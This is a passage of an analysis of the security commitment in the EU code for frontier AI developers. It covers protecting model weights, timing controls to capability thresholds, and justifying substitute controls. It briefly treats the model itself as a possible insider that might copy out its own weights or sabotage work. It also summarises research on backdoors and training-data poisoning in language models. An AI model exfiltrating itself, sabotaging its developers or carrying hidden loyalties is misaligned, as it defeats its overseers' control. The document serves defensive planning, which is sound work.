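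Permission to use the weights also expires. The server has to renew it on a schedule, and a server that misses a renewal must stop serving the model and erase the key. This lets the developer withdraw access from a customer, provided the server has a reliable clock and erases the key from memory. Siddique warns that a status change in the software does not prove that the key was erased.

### What attestation leaves open

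The public evidence for the manifest is still limited. In Siddique's demonstration, the service released a key for the approved measurement and refused it for an altered one, but both the hardware evidence and the key were artificial. The suite of 91 checks tests the logic of the protocol but skips the cryptographic checks on graphics processors, which would do most of the computation in running a large model. Siddique describes the suite as a self-test rather than independent certification. The company OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 processor and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies.

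Even on real hardware, attestation identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. A server running an approved program passes every check even if that program has a function that exports the weights, so somebody has to read the code before approving its measurement. Kerner reports that the Canadian company Cohere uses confidential computing to keep customers' data from its own staff and from cloud companies, and that it plans to publish its serving software so that independent auditors can look for leaks of this kind.

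Physical attacks are harder to deal with. Help Net Security calls such attacks on confidential computing chips "real and documented", and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract the secret key that the hardware uses to sign its statements. They could then sign a false statement about any software, and the checking service could not distinguish it from a true one. The stolen key would keep working until someone discovered the theft and revoked it.

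How serious this is depends on where the machine is. In the developer's own data centre, an attacker must first get past the entry controls and inspections that Appendix 4 also lists. On a customer's premises, the attacker may own the building. The same confidential computing therefore protects less on a customer's premises, the setting for which OPAQUE designed its manifest, than in the developer's data centre.

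Confidential computing has nevertheless advanced since mid-2024, when RAND's experts thought it unready for production. Cohere now offers a model service that runs on it, although to protect customers' data rather than weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked its use for weights, code and data fourth among the most important areas for further work, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. Both rankings suggest that the field considers the protection of weights in use unfinished.

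### People and programs that need access

Some people and programs have to use the weights, and a thief can take over their access. For example, researchers run experiments on the model, and the serving software sends it customers' requests. Each of these routes is an interface, and the Code's third group of measures is meant to limit the number of interfaces and what each one allows.

A signatory must explicitly authorise each person and program and review these authorisations at least every six months. People must then prove their identity with more than one factor, such as a password and a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to gain access. This doesn't stop an authorised engineer who decides to steal, because the listed measure doesn't require a second person to approve what the engineer does.

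A security team or automated tools have to review the interface's code for flaws that could leak data. The signatory also has to limit how many people have "non-hardened" access. A hardened interface might let a researcher run an experiment and see the result but not copy the weights.

An output rate limit slows the theft of model weights, which are large files. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 23 days if the interface allowed only 1 megabyte per second.

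The delay is useful only if someone notices the copying before it finishes. Appendix 4 therefore also lists monitoring tools on all networks and devices, and a security team that responds to their alerts. A thief could still use ten interfaces at once, each within its own limit, and finish in little more than two days. An egress limit, which caps the total data leaving a protected network in a given time, would stop this. The Code doesn't list egress limits, though they would fit the same objective.

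Background checks screen insiders before they have any access, with the stated objective of stopping people who take a job in order to reach the weights. They cover employees and contractors who can read or change the weights, or "might reasonably obtain" that ability, and those who could reach the systems that control such access. The checks are much less likely to identify an engineer who is honest when hired but takes a bribe from a criminal group three years later. The Code partly addresses that case by listing periodic staff integrity tests and training in how to recognise and report insider threats.

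The measures against insiders also cover the model itself as a possible insider, since it might copy its own weights out (self-exfiltration) or sabotage the developer's work. The listed measure against self-exfiltration is running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment.

### How much room the wording leaves

Signatories may substitute other measures, but the list's wording also gives them much of their flexibility. Five of the 25 measures apply only "as appropriate": encryption in transport and storage, confidential computing, external security reviews, red-teaming, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. The encryption entry requires signatories to ensure that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", where "as appropriate" seems to leave "always" with little effect.

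The listed measure on confidential computing applies "as appropriate", a phrase better read as qualifying the measure, not the objective. Appendix 4 separately requires signatories to achieve each objective, so a developer without confidential computing must still prevent unauthorised access to weights during use, and its Model Report must explain how its protections meet the security goal. Under the weaker reading, a developer could decide that confidential computing is not appropriate for a particular model and argue that it has not deviated from the listed measure because the measure does not apply. It would then owe the AI Office no justification for an alternative measure.

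The objectives differ in strength. Seven require "prevention" of a risk and eight require "reduction", while the other ten use different terms, such as accountability, awareness or detection. All but one of the objectives for the weights themselves require prevention. The objectives for phishing, malware and software flaws require only reduction, presumably because no company can stop every employee from opening a malicious attachment.

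The required level of protection can depend on how weights might get out. A signatory must prevent anyone from copying weights to an unmanaged device without authorisation, but need only reduce the risk that weights leak through an interface. This distinction is sensible because an interface has to release some data to be useful, while a storage server can do its job without allowing copies to a laptop.

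Nobody can guarantee that a control will stop every possible attacker, so "prevention" makes most sense when read with the security goal, as reliably stopping the attackers the developer has named. "Reduction" is vaguer because the Code does not say how much is enough, but a tiny improvement is not automatically enough, because the remaining systemic risk must be acceptable. An alternative measure therefore has a higher standard to meet when the objective is prevention rather than reduction.

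The list gives only two figures, the strength of encryption and the six-month check on access. Elsewhere it calls for "regular" inspections, "frequent" red-teaming and "periodic" integrity tests, and a developer could use any of these words to describe one test a year.

### Algorithmic know-how

Appendix 4 covers weights at length but includes almost nothing about the knowledge needed to create them. That knowledge includes training methods and design ideas that make models better or cheaper, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. RAND reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months among language models tested from 2012 to 2023. A rival that stole several years of such improvements could train a comparable model for much less money, without access to the original weights.

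RAND's July 2026 study identified 44 attack vectors against this knowledge, compared with 38 against weights. Many depend on people rather than computers. The experts it consulted rated human intelligence operations and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker. An output rate limit will not stop an employee from accidentally giving away an idea at a conference.

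RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people and few devices hold a complete insight. Its five security levels for insights correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. The first two mostly extend normal company practice. The third adds formal data classification, insider-threat programmes and separated networks. At the top two levels, RAND expects measures such as shielded facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, some of which it thinks would need government help.

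These levels apply in addition to the protection of weights, partly because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. But a developer can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

Some of the Code's measures incidentally protect know-how. For example, phishing filters and network controls make it harder to steal research documents as well as weights. However, the background checks depend on access to weights or to the systems that guard them, so they don't cover a researcher who understands the developer's most valuable training method but could not reasonably obtain such access.

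The legal reason for this gap is that the duty in Article 55 of the AI Act covers only the model and its physical infrastructure. The practical reason is that someone who steals a method still has to gather data and pay for training, while someone who steals the weights can run the model at once. Both reasons support giving weights priority, but they are weaker grounds for leaving know-how out altogether, because RAND warns that some insights might lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities.

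### Hidden tampering with a model

An attacker may want to change a model rather than copy it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect through ordinary performance tests. Subversion may involve a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a certain trigger. They also describe a more speculative threat, "secret loyalties", in which a future model would work for the attacker across many situations without any trigger.

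An attacker may be able to compromise a model without breaking in, by getting malicious documents into its training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 such documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed about the same as the models and their training sets grew. The research did not test frontier models, which are far larger, but the result is a reason to worry that they may be vulnerable too.

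An attacker who can change a model's weights may need to alter only a small fraction of them. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They worked on openly published models, which anyone may modify. To do the same to a closed model, an attacker would need write access, which several of the listed measures make harder to get.

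The Code lists only one measure specifically against sabotage of training and use, which is to check training data "for indications of tampering". Its objective is to reduce the risk of sabotage rather than prevent sabotage entirely. The check addresses poisoned documents, though 250 of them are hard to find in a very large collection. No listed measure requires a developer to confirm that the weights it loads are the same ones it finished training.

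A digital signature could reveal whether a model's files have been changed. In the model-signing format that NVIDIA uses, the publisher lists a cryptographic fingerprint for each file and signs the whole list. If anyone later changes a file, its fingerprint will no longer match the one on the list. The Weight Custody Manifest can link to such a signature. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) also recommends that producers attach signed claims about their models, because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data or process.

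Signing requires fewer resources than confidential computing, so its absence from Appendix 4 is rather surprising. But it would not detect poisoning that took place before the developer signed, because the signed model would already contain the backdoor. The developer has to examine the training data and the model itself to detect such poisoning, and Banerjee and Aarne consider the methods for both significantly underdeveloped. They also found no scale for tampering equivalent to RAND's scale for theft. A signatory can say that it intends to stop saboteurs of a certain strength, but it has no shared benchmark for the protection this requires.

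## Adding protection as models become more capable

Signatories do not need to have every control in place when they start developing a model. The staging clause of Measure 6.2 in the European Commission's text allows protections to increase as capabilities grow "along the entire model lifecycle", but it does not specify which controls may wait or for how long. Other parts of the Code partly determine this, and the rest depends on how long the controls take to build.

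### What the staging clause permits

The clause ties any delay to capability. A signatory can argue that a control may wait because its present model is not dangerous enough to need it, but a tight budget is a weaker argument because it does not make the model less capable. The "entire model lifecycle" includes development before release, so the clause gives no general permission to leave weights poorly protected until release.

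Signatories must stage their controls "appropriately". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" and its variations as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A more workable reading applies this test to the schedule as a whole, so that a control may come later if the protections already in force keep the risk acceptable for the current model. A literal reading would forbid almost every delay, because postponing a control is rarely necessary to reduce risk.

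Signatories already have to produce the outline of such a schedule. They have to define risk tiers and the protections each one requires, and forecast roughly when they will reach the next tier. The forecasts may draw on surveys and on estimates made with other developers.

Measure 4.2 sets the deadline for adding protection by banning signatories from proceeding when a risk is unacceptable or when they can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. A developer that expects to cross a threshold in two months, but needs six more months to finish its protections, therefore cannot carry on until it reaches the threshold. The Code does not define "soon". It would make sense to measure it against the time needed to respond, so that a threshold a year away counts as soon if the necessary control takes a year to build.

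Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin, which moves the deadline even earlier, so the next tier's protections should be in place before tests show that a model has reached that tier.

Three American agencies have since published a looser version of the same rule. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that the agencies issued in October 2026 for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. One is to assess the risks before a training run and to start or resume it only when the leadership is satisfied. The Code is stricter because signatories must set out in advance what risk they will accept and justify those criteria to the AI Office.

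### Which controls should come first

The clause treats all controls alike, but some are much less useful if added late. Encryption can start with the next model, because that model's files do not exist until training begins. A registry of copies can also start with the next model, as long as it includes that model's first saved file.

Controls against insiders and hidden intruders have to start much earlier. Encrypting a new model's files will not remove an intruder who is already in the network, and background checks on recruits will not screen an engineer who joined two years ago. The developer also has to check data for tampering before training on it.

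It therefore makes sense to start with network access, monitoring and staff, then add more specialised protection for weights before a model needs it. Confidential computing can wait longer than background checks, but it may require new servers that take months to order and test.

RAND (2024) wanted developers to start on a broad set of measures at once. Its priorities were keeping all copies of the model weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, hardening interfaces, commissioning outside red-teaming, layering defences, setting up an insider-threat programme and using confidential computing. None of these was in wide use, but RAND considered them all feasible within a year. Confidential computing was not yet ready for production, so the estimate presumably included time for some development work.

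### Working back from the threshold

A developer can meet the deadline only if it starts early enough. The latest safe starting date follows from a subtraction:

latest start = expected threshold date − build time − margin for forecast error

The threshold date should be the day weights with the dangerous ability first exist, which may be months before release. Build time runs from the decision to build a control until that control withstands a realistic attack, so it includes ordering equipment, red-teaming and fixing the weaknesses found.

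The margin depends on how uncertain both estimates are, and on how large a chance of being late the developer will accept. If the two errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, then:

margin = z × √(σ_T² + σ_B²)

Here σ_T and σ_B are the standard deviations (the typical errors) of the threshold date and the build time. The multiplier z is 1.28 if the developer accepts a 10 percent chance of being late and 2.33 if it accepts only 1 percent.

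Suppose a developer expects to reach a threshold on 1 January 2028, give or take three months, and needs nine months to build the protection, give or take two. The combined error is √13, or about 3.6 months. To keep the chance of being late to 10 percent, the developer needs a margin of 4.6 months, so work has to start by mid-November 2026. For a 1 percent chance, the margin grows to 8.4 months and work has to start in July 2026. If the developer allows no margin and starts on 1 April 2027, it has a 50 percent chance of being late.

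Real errors don't follow a neat bell curve. A new model can pass a threshold that forecasters expected only its successor to reach, and security projects can run late by more than they ever finish early. A company that tests for the ability every three months may also learn of it three months late. These are reasons for a wider margin than the formula gives, particularly where a theft could do the most harm.

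### RAND's build time and OpenAI's seven months

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls to be implemented step by step within 6 to 12 months, so a company starting from nothing would have to complete an average of 22 to 44 a month. The company would gain some protection along the way, but a thief could still use any route that remained open.

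Capabilities can rise just as quickly. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a precaution explained in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

If a developer on the same timetable had started implementing RAND's framework on the day of its first "High" model, the fastest build would have finished on 5 August 2026, less than four weeks before the "Critical" designation, and the slowest in February 2027, five months after it. To finish a twelve-month build by 1 September 2026, the developer would have had to start on 1 September 2025, five months before it had a "High" model. Finishing three months earlier would have required starting in June 2025.

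The pairing is only illustrative. OpenAI's framework does not use RAND's levels, and SL3 would be a weak goal for a "Critical" cyber model, which a foreign intelligence service might well want to steal. OpenAI also had many controls in place already. The date a company announces a designation may differ from the date its models acquired the ability, and one interval at one company is weak evidence of how long the next interval will be. Still, the example shows that waiting for one threshold before preparing for the next can leave too little time.

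The Code's reporting periods are short compared with the time some controls take to build. A Model Report must describe in general terms how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months, and which new protections it plans for more advanced models. A control that takes a year to build might not appear in the report until months after work on it should have begun. Signatories must also review their safety frameworks at least every twelve months, looking twelve months ahead. That period equals RAND's longest build time for SL3, which leaves no margin.

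### Buildings, chips and staff for the highest level

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies and aims to make SL5, the top level on RAND's scale, achievable by 2028 or 2029. As updated in June 2026, the standard has 43 controls, far fewer than for SL3, because this version covers only the facilities, hardware and workforce that developers must plan years in advance. It leaves most other controls to later versions.

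The buildings follow US government rules for rooms used to handle intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, and shielding stops electromagnetic signals from escaping. A developer can install new software in a finished data centre, but might have to rebuild it to add continuous shielding.

The chips need protection against physical tampering and memory that the host computer cannot read. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so an AI developer has to approach chipmakers while they are still designing a chip's architecture. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on a secure environment in a separate processor to isolate their memory.

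Vetting staff also takes time. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Vetting for that clearance includes interviews with the candidate and with referees, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help.

Companies may even have to change how they train models. Under the draft standard, the systems that use the weights directly sit in an enclave within one building, and the enclave's outside connection is too slow for anyone to copy the weights out quickly. Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. As the draft acknowledges, that could rule out training a model across several distant sites, unless researchers find another method.

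The task force distinguishes being ready for SL5 from operating at it. It wants a developer to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the building, chips and vetted staff are already in place. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's study of weight theft, argues on economic grounds that the United States should develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily deploying them all at once. Preparing does not by itself slow AI research, but operating under the full restrictions would. He writes that if the country needed SL5 tomorrow, it would still be years from achieving it.

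A developer might pay for protection it never uses, and Nevo puts the cost of full-scale facilities in the tens of billions of dollars. But much of the early work, such as feasibility studies, small pilot sites and requests to chipmakers, should cost far less. A pilot site could also house a model that turned out to be more dangerous than its developer had expected.

Under the scheduling rule, even the task force's timetable may be late. The task force's main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. If the timetable and OpenAI's forecast are both right, the capability could arrive in the same year as the protection or a year earlier, leaving no margin.

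A narrower version of SL5 may be available sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that run trained models at SL5, and concludes that developers could build them today with proven technology. The facilities still need detailed design and prototypes. Because they would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit a finished model with a few important users, but a company that trains models and changes its software every day would still need the protection that the task force expects in 2028 or 2029.

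### Early activation, and pauses when protection is late

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, before it had established that the model had reached the weapons threshold that required them. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It described the activation as precautionary and provisional, so it could relax the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

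The security part of ASL-3 had more than 100 controls. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit outbound data from its protected systems. The deployment part included classifiers that checked requests and answers in real time for help with weapons.

This approach avoids having to prove that a model has crossed a threshold, which is difficult. A developer that waits for proof may run the model without adequate protection while its evaluators argue about the results. If it acts as soon as it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, at worst it spends money unnecessarily for a while. Anthropic could act this early only because it had built most of the controls in advance. It had also made the standard easier to meet eight days before the activation, when a new version of its policy excluded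 sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. A developer can meet a deadline by lowering the standard, so a fair check has to compare the protection with the original goal as well as with the date.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). The company separately paused some training after the Hugging Face incident.

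The pause followed the logic of Measure 4.2, because work without the required protection did not proceed. It also implies that the capability arrived before the protection, since OpenAI would have had nothing to pause if every project had already met the strengthened requirements. Stopping work limits further exposure but cannot undo any access an intruder already had. It also takes time from researchers when the model is most valuable, a loss that strengthening security earlier could avoid.

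A developer has to be willing to pause development if its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to doing so. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

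The argument for the change is reasonable. If a company stops while an equally capable rival with weaker protections continues, the public may gain little and the rival may move ahead. But the prospect of a pause gives a security deadline its force, because a team that knows the next training run will go ahead regardless has less power to insist on finishing its controls. The company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. For models covered by the Code, the change should make no difference, because Anthropic has signed the Code and Measure 4.2 contains no exception for a developer whose competitors are close behind.

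### When the duty ends

A developer may also reduce protection as a model ages. The Code exempts a model from Commitment 6 once its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that the public can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

On that estimate, a model that leads the field on its release day stays covered for about four months afterwards. If the company had it for three months before release, the duty lasts about seven months in all. A model two months behind the leader at release would be covered for only about two months afterwards. These are averages, and the gap could widen if developers of open models stopped publishing their best work.

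Seven months is short compared with the time needed to build protection. A developer that began RAND's SL3 framework when a model's weights first existed would finish between one month before the duty ended and five months after. Staging therefore makes little sense if the developer plans for each model separately. It has to prepare its systems for the models it expects to have next year. A company that releases a leading model every few months will always have at least one that Commitment 6 covers, so the exemption mainly relieves it of guarding old copies.

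This exemption needs care because it is based on what a thief would gain, while Commitment 6 also protects against sabotage. A model that open alternatives have overtaken may still answer millions of requests a day, and a hidden backdoor in it could harm its users however good those alternatives are. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity and contains no such exemption, so a developer that dropped all protection of a widely used model could still breach the law if the model presented systemic risk.

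### What counts as "inferior"

The four-month estimate treats capability as a single quantity, but a model can be behind in one field and ahead in another. The table gives invented test scores out of 100 for a closed model and two open ones.

| Ability | Closed model | Open model A | Open model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| Cyber operations | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| AI research | 50 | 55 | 45 |
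| Average | 60 | 62 | 57 |

If abilities are averaged, the closed model is inferior to open model A and the duty ends. If each ability is compared separately, the closed model is not inferior to either open model, because it beats A at cyber operations and B at biology and AI research. A thief could download both open models and use the better one for each task, which would offer some reassurance. But a single attack may need several abilities at once, and the exemption refers to "at least one model" rather than to everything available.

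Comparing models one ability at a time suits the Code's purpose better than comparing their average ability. Under the Code's recitals, each measure should be interpreted in light of the aim of mitigating systemic risks, and those risks come from particular abilities. The duty then lasts until an open model has overtaken the closed one in every ability that matters for those risks. If open models would take three months to catch up in biology, four in AI research and ten in cyber operations, the developer has to protect the weights for at least ten months.

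Appendix 2.2 of the Code sets out a comparison of this kind. It lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which reduces some of the signatory's other duties. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. The signatory must also allow for measurement error and for what it does not know about the reference model. Commitment 6 does not refer to this test, but adopting it is probably the best way for a developer to defend its use of the exemption.

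For this comparison, the glossary treats each version of a model as a separate model, so an open model might overtake the general version but not one that the developer has trained further for cyber operations. The general version would then be exempt, even though the two may share most of their weights. A thief who took it could repeat some of the extra training, so the cautious course is to protect every version until the strongest one qualifies for the exemption.

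Reliable scores for the open models may also be hard to find. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes for the particular risks of open release, and most met none. Ordinary benchmark results may exist for many of these models, but they do not necessarily measure how well a model would help with a weapon or a cyberattack after someone removed its safeguards. A developer that wants to stop guarding its own model may have to do its own testing of the open model's ability to help with such attacks.

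## What an argument for an alternative control must show

Measure 6.2 of the Code also lets a developer replace a listed measure, as long as the substitute achieves the same objective. Older security standards allow similar substitutions, but they specify in much more detail what the argument for a substitute must contain and who must approve it.

### What the deviation clause requires

Under the clause, a developer must show that a substitute meets an objective, not that it matches the control it replaces. For example, one objective in Appendix 4 is to reduce the risk from malware and malicious use of portable devices. The listed measure is a policy on removable media, such as memory sticks. A developer might instead disable the USB ports on its staff computers. The developer must then show that disabling the ports reduces the risk from the attackers in its security goal, but not that it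 works at least as well as the policy.

Each substitute must achieve the "respective" objective, meaning that of the measure it replaces. A developer therefore can't offset weak control of network access with excellent locks on its data centre. The clause refers to "mitigations" in the plural, so several controls may together replace one. The permission to stage controls covers all "required security mitigations", which presumably includes substitutes, so a developer may delay a substitute on the same terms as a listed measure.

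### When a listed measure is stronger or weaker than its objective

The recital on innovation in the European Commission's text uses a different test, "equal or superior" outcomes. It doesn't specify the baseline, but the listed measures are the obvious candidate. The recital concerns credit for new methods and their wider use, so it probably adds no condition to Measure 6.2.

A substitute can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that limiting the number of people with direct access to the weights would cut the risk from insiders by 80 percent, and that a substitute would cut it by 60 percent. The substitute would meet this objective, which requires only that the risk be reduced, but it would fail the test of equal outcome. The developer would still have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

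Now suppose that the policy on memory sticks cuts the risk by only 5 percent because most employees ignore it. A substitute could match that effect, but a developer could hardly claim that it achieves the objective against a serious attacker. The developer couldn't defend the substitute by pointing out that the listed measure is no better, because the clause doesn't use the listed measure as its standard.

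A rival that kept the ineffective policy would not have to write a separate justification, because only developers that depart from the list must do so. It would still have to meet its security goal and, under Appendix 4, achieve the same objective, so the policy alone may not be enough. But the extra requirement for departures gives companies some reason to keep a weak listed measure when they could replace it with a better one.

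A developer should first show that the substitute achieves the objective against the attackers in its security goal, then say whether the substitute is stronger or weaker than the listed measure. If it is weaker, the developer should explain why the difference doesn't matter for this model.

### The justification in the Model Report

Measure 7.3 requires a signatory that replaces a listed measure to justify in its Model Report how the substitute achieves the objective. Measure 7.3 doesn't specify what evidence the justification needs, so a single paragraph asserting that the substitute works might satisfy the wording. It also doesn't require the signatory to explain why it made the change, describe any new risks, or name the person responsible.

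The AI Office may also receive the justification late. A signatory normally submits its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it needn't contain the details of security controls. The AI Office could therefore first read about a substitute three weeks after release, when the substitute may already have been protecting the weights for months.

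A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The signatory must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail. The failure of a substitute control requires an update only if it materially undermines the overall case, and a developer might well argue that its other controls make up for the loss.

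For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months. One exception is when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, tends to do and has access to) have not changed. This exception suits security poorly, because protection can weaken while the model stays the same. For instance, an engineer might discover a way around a substitute control the day after release.

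### The larger claim open to developers outside the Code

A developer that hasn't signed the Code has to defend its whole approach. Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, unless it complies with a European harmonised standard, which European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request.

"Alternative" here means another way to comply with the law, whereas in Measure 6.2 it means another way to achieve one objective. The developer has to show adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Because it has no agreed list of objectives to work through, it has more to prove than a signatory but also more freedom. It could use Appendix 4 as a guide or argue for a quite different design.

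The sentence in Article 55(2) refers to developers that "do not adhere" to a code "or do not comply" with a standard. Read literally, it covers a signatory that follows the Code but no standard. That can't be the intention, because the Article separately lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. A signatory that replaces a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective is still following the Code and shouldn't have to demonstrate compliance another way. If the substitute fails to achieve the objective, the signatory has departed from the Code on that point and presumably has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

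Developers may rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Once a standard covers the security of these models, a developer will have to check its substitute controls against that standard's rules, which may be stricter.

### Substitutes in government systems and card payments

American federal agencies have an established procedure for substituting security controls. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains three standard sets of controls, called baselines, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An agency starts from one baseline and may replace a control in it with a "compensating control".

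Businesses that handle payment cards follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which allows substitutes in two ways. A business that cannot meet a requirement as written may use a compensating control, and one that prefers to meet it another way may use the "customized approach". The table compares these two options with the Code.

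| Route | When it is open | Test for the substitute | Written record | Who approves or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code, Measure 6.2 | Any reason, it seems | Achieves the respective objective | Justification in the Model Report | The developer decides, and the AI Office receives the report |
| NIST compensating control | The baseline control is infeasible, too costly or harmful to the organisation's work | "Equivalent or comparable protection" | Security plan, with reasons for the change | Responsible officials in the organisation |
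| PCI DSS compensating control | A legitimate, documented technical or business constraint | Meets the requirement's "intent and rigor", with a similar level of defence | Six-part worksheet | An assessor, every year |
| PCI DSS customised approach | The business prefers another method | Meets the stated objective | Controls matrix, risk analysis and test results | An assessor, who devises and runs separate tests |

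NIST expects agencies to look for a substitute in its catalogue of controls before inventing one. For example, a small office that can't divide a sensitive task between two people might use more frequent audits or stricter staff screening instead. Some substitutes last only until the agency updates its system. The agency also has to assess and accept any risk the substitute creates.

An alternative that offers "comparable protection" protects only as well as the control it replaces. NIST wrote its baselines without assuming that an organisation faces insider threats or advanced attackers who stay hidden in its network, and it advises organisations that do face them to add controls. An AI developer could therefore fully match a baseline control and still be exposed to the people most likely to steal its weights. Under the Code, an alternative is instead judged against an objective and a security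 goal, which avoids this problem if the developer has set a sensible goal.

The worksheet for PCI DSS compensating controls requires more than the Code's justification does. The business has to record the constraint, the substitute, the objective, any added risk, the tests it has done, and how it will keep the control working. It can't use a substitute to excuse a task it missed in the past, but it may combine several controls. If a supplier hasn't yet released a fix for a flaw, for example, the business might isolate the affected part of its network, limit which devices can reach it, and monitor all traffic to it.

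Measure 6.2 is closest to the customised approach, since both let a company choose its own method and judge it by whether it meets an objective. But a business that assesses itself by questionnaire can't use PCI DSS's customised approach, and some requirements aren't eligible for it. WithPCI's *12.3.2 A targeted risk analysis is performed for each PCI DSS requirement* reproduces two other conditions, that senior management must approve the evidence and that the business must repeat its risk analysis at least once every 12 months. The Code allows substitution for every listed measure and doesn't require a separate test by an outsider.

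There are reasons for the Code's lighter procedure. Only a few companies are likely to use it, and the AI Office can question each one directly. Card payment assessors also work with familiar technology, while few people have experience testing protections for a frontier model's weights. But this shortage of testers is also a reason to want better evidence from the developer, because outsiders have less experience to draw on when that evidence is incomplete.

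### What is known about misuse

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* describes both routes as "often misunderstood" and warns that an assessor may be unable to confirm that a control works if the business has documented it poorly. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS Compensating Controls vs. the Customized Approach* (2026) stresses that compensating controls are a reactive option for a business that cannot meet the requirement directly.

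Several rules also suggest what worried their drafters. NIST says that compensating controls are not a way to avoid complying with requirements. Under PCI DSS, a business can't present a control that the standard already requires for the same item as a replacement. An assessor who helped design a customised control can't test it.

None of this shows how often companies misuse substitutes, or whether substitutes fail more often than the controls they replace. Drafters may prohibit a practice because it has led to real abuse, or only because they foresaw that it could. The AI Office therefore has no known failure rate to apply to a developer's proposal, and the case for each substitute has to rest on evidence about that substitute.

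### Building the argument step by step

A developer can combine the Code's objective and security goal with the fields of the PCI DSS worksheet. It also needs a list of attack routes, for which RAND's 38 vectors are a reasonable starting point. The argument then has six steps:

1. State the mitigation objective and the attackers that the security goal covers.
2. List the attack routes that the listed measure blocks or makes harder.
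3. Show what blocks each of those routes now.
4. Look for routes that the substitute opens, and for single failures that would disable it together with other controls.
5. Give the results of tests in which people tried to defeat the substitute.
6. State the remaining risk, the conditions under which the argument expires, and who is responsible for the substitute.

Suppose the developer that disabled its USB ports wants to stop crime syndicates and insiders. It disables the ports through management software that controls the settings of every staff computer. The table compares the policy with the substitute on four routes.

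| Attack route | Policy on removable media | Ports disabled by software |
|---|---|---|
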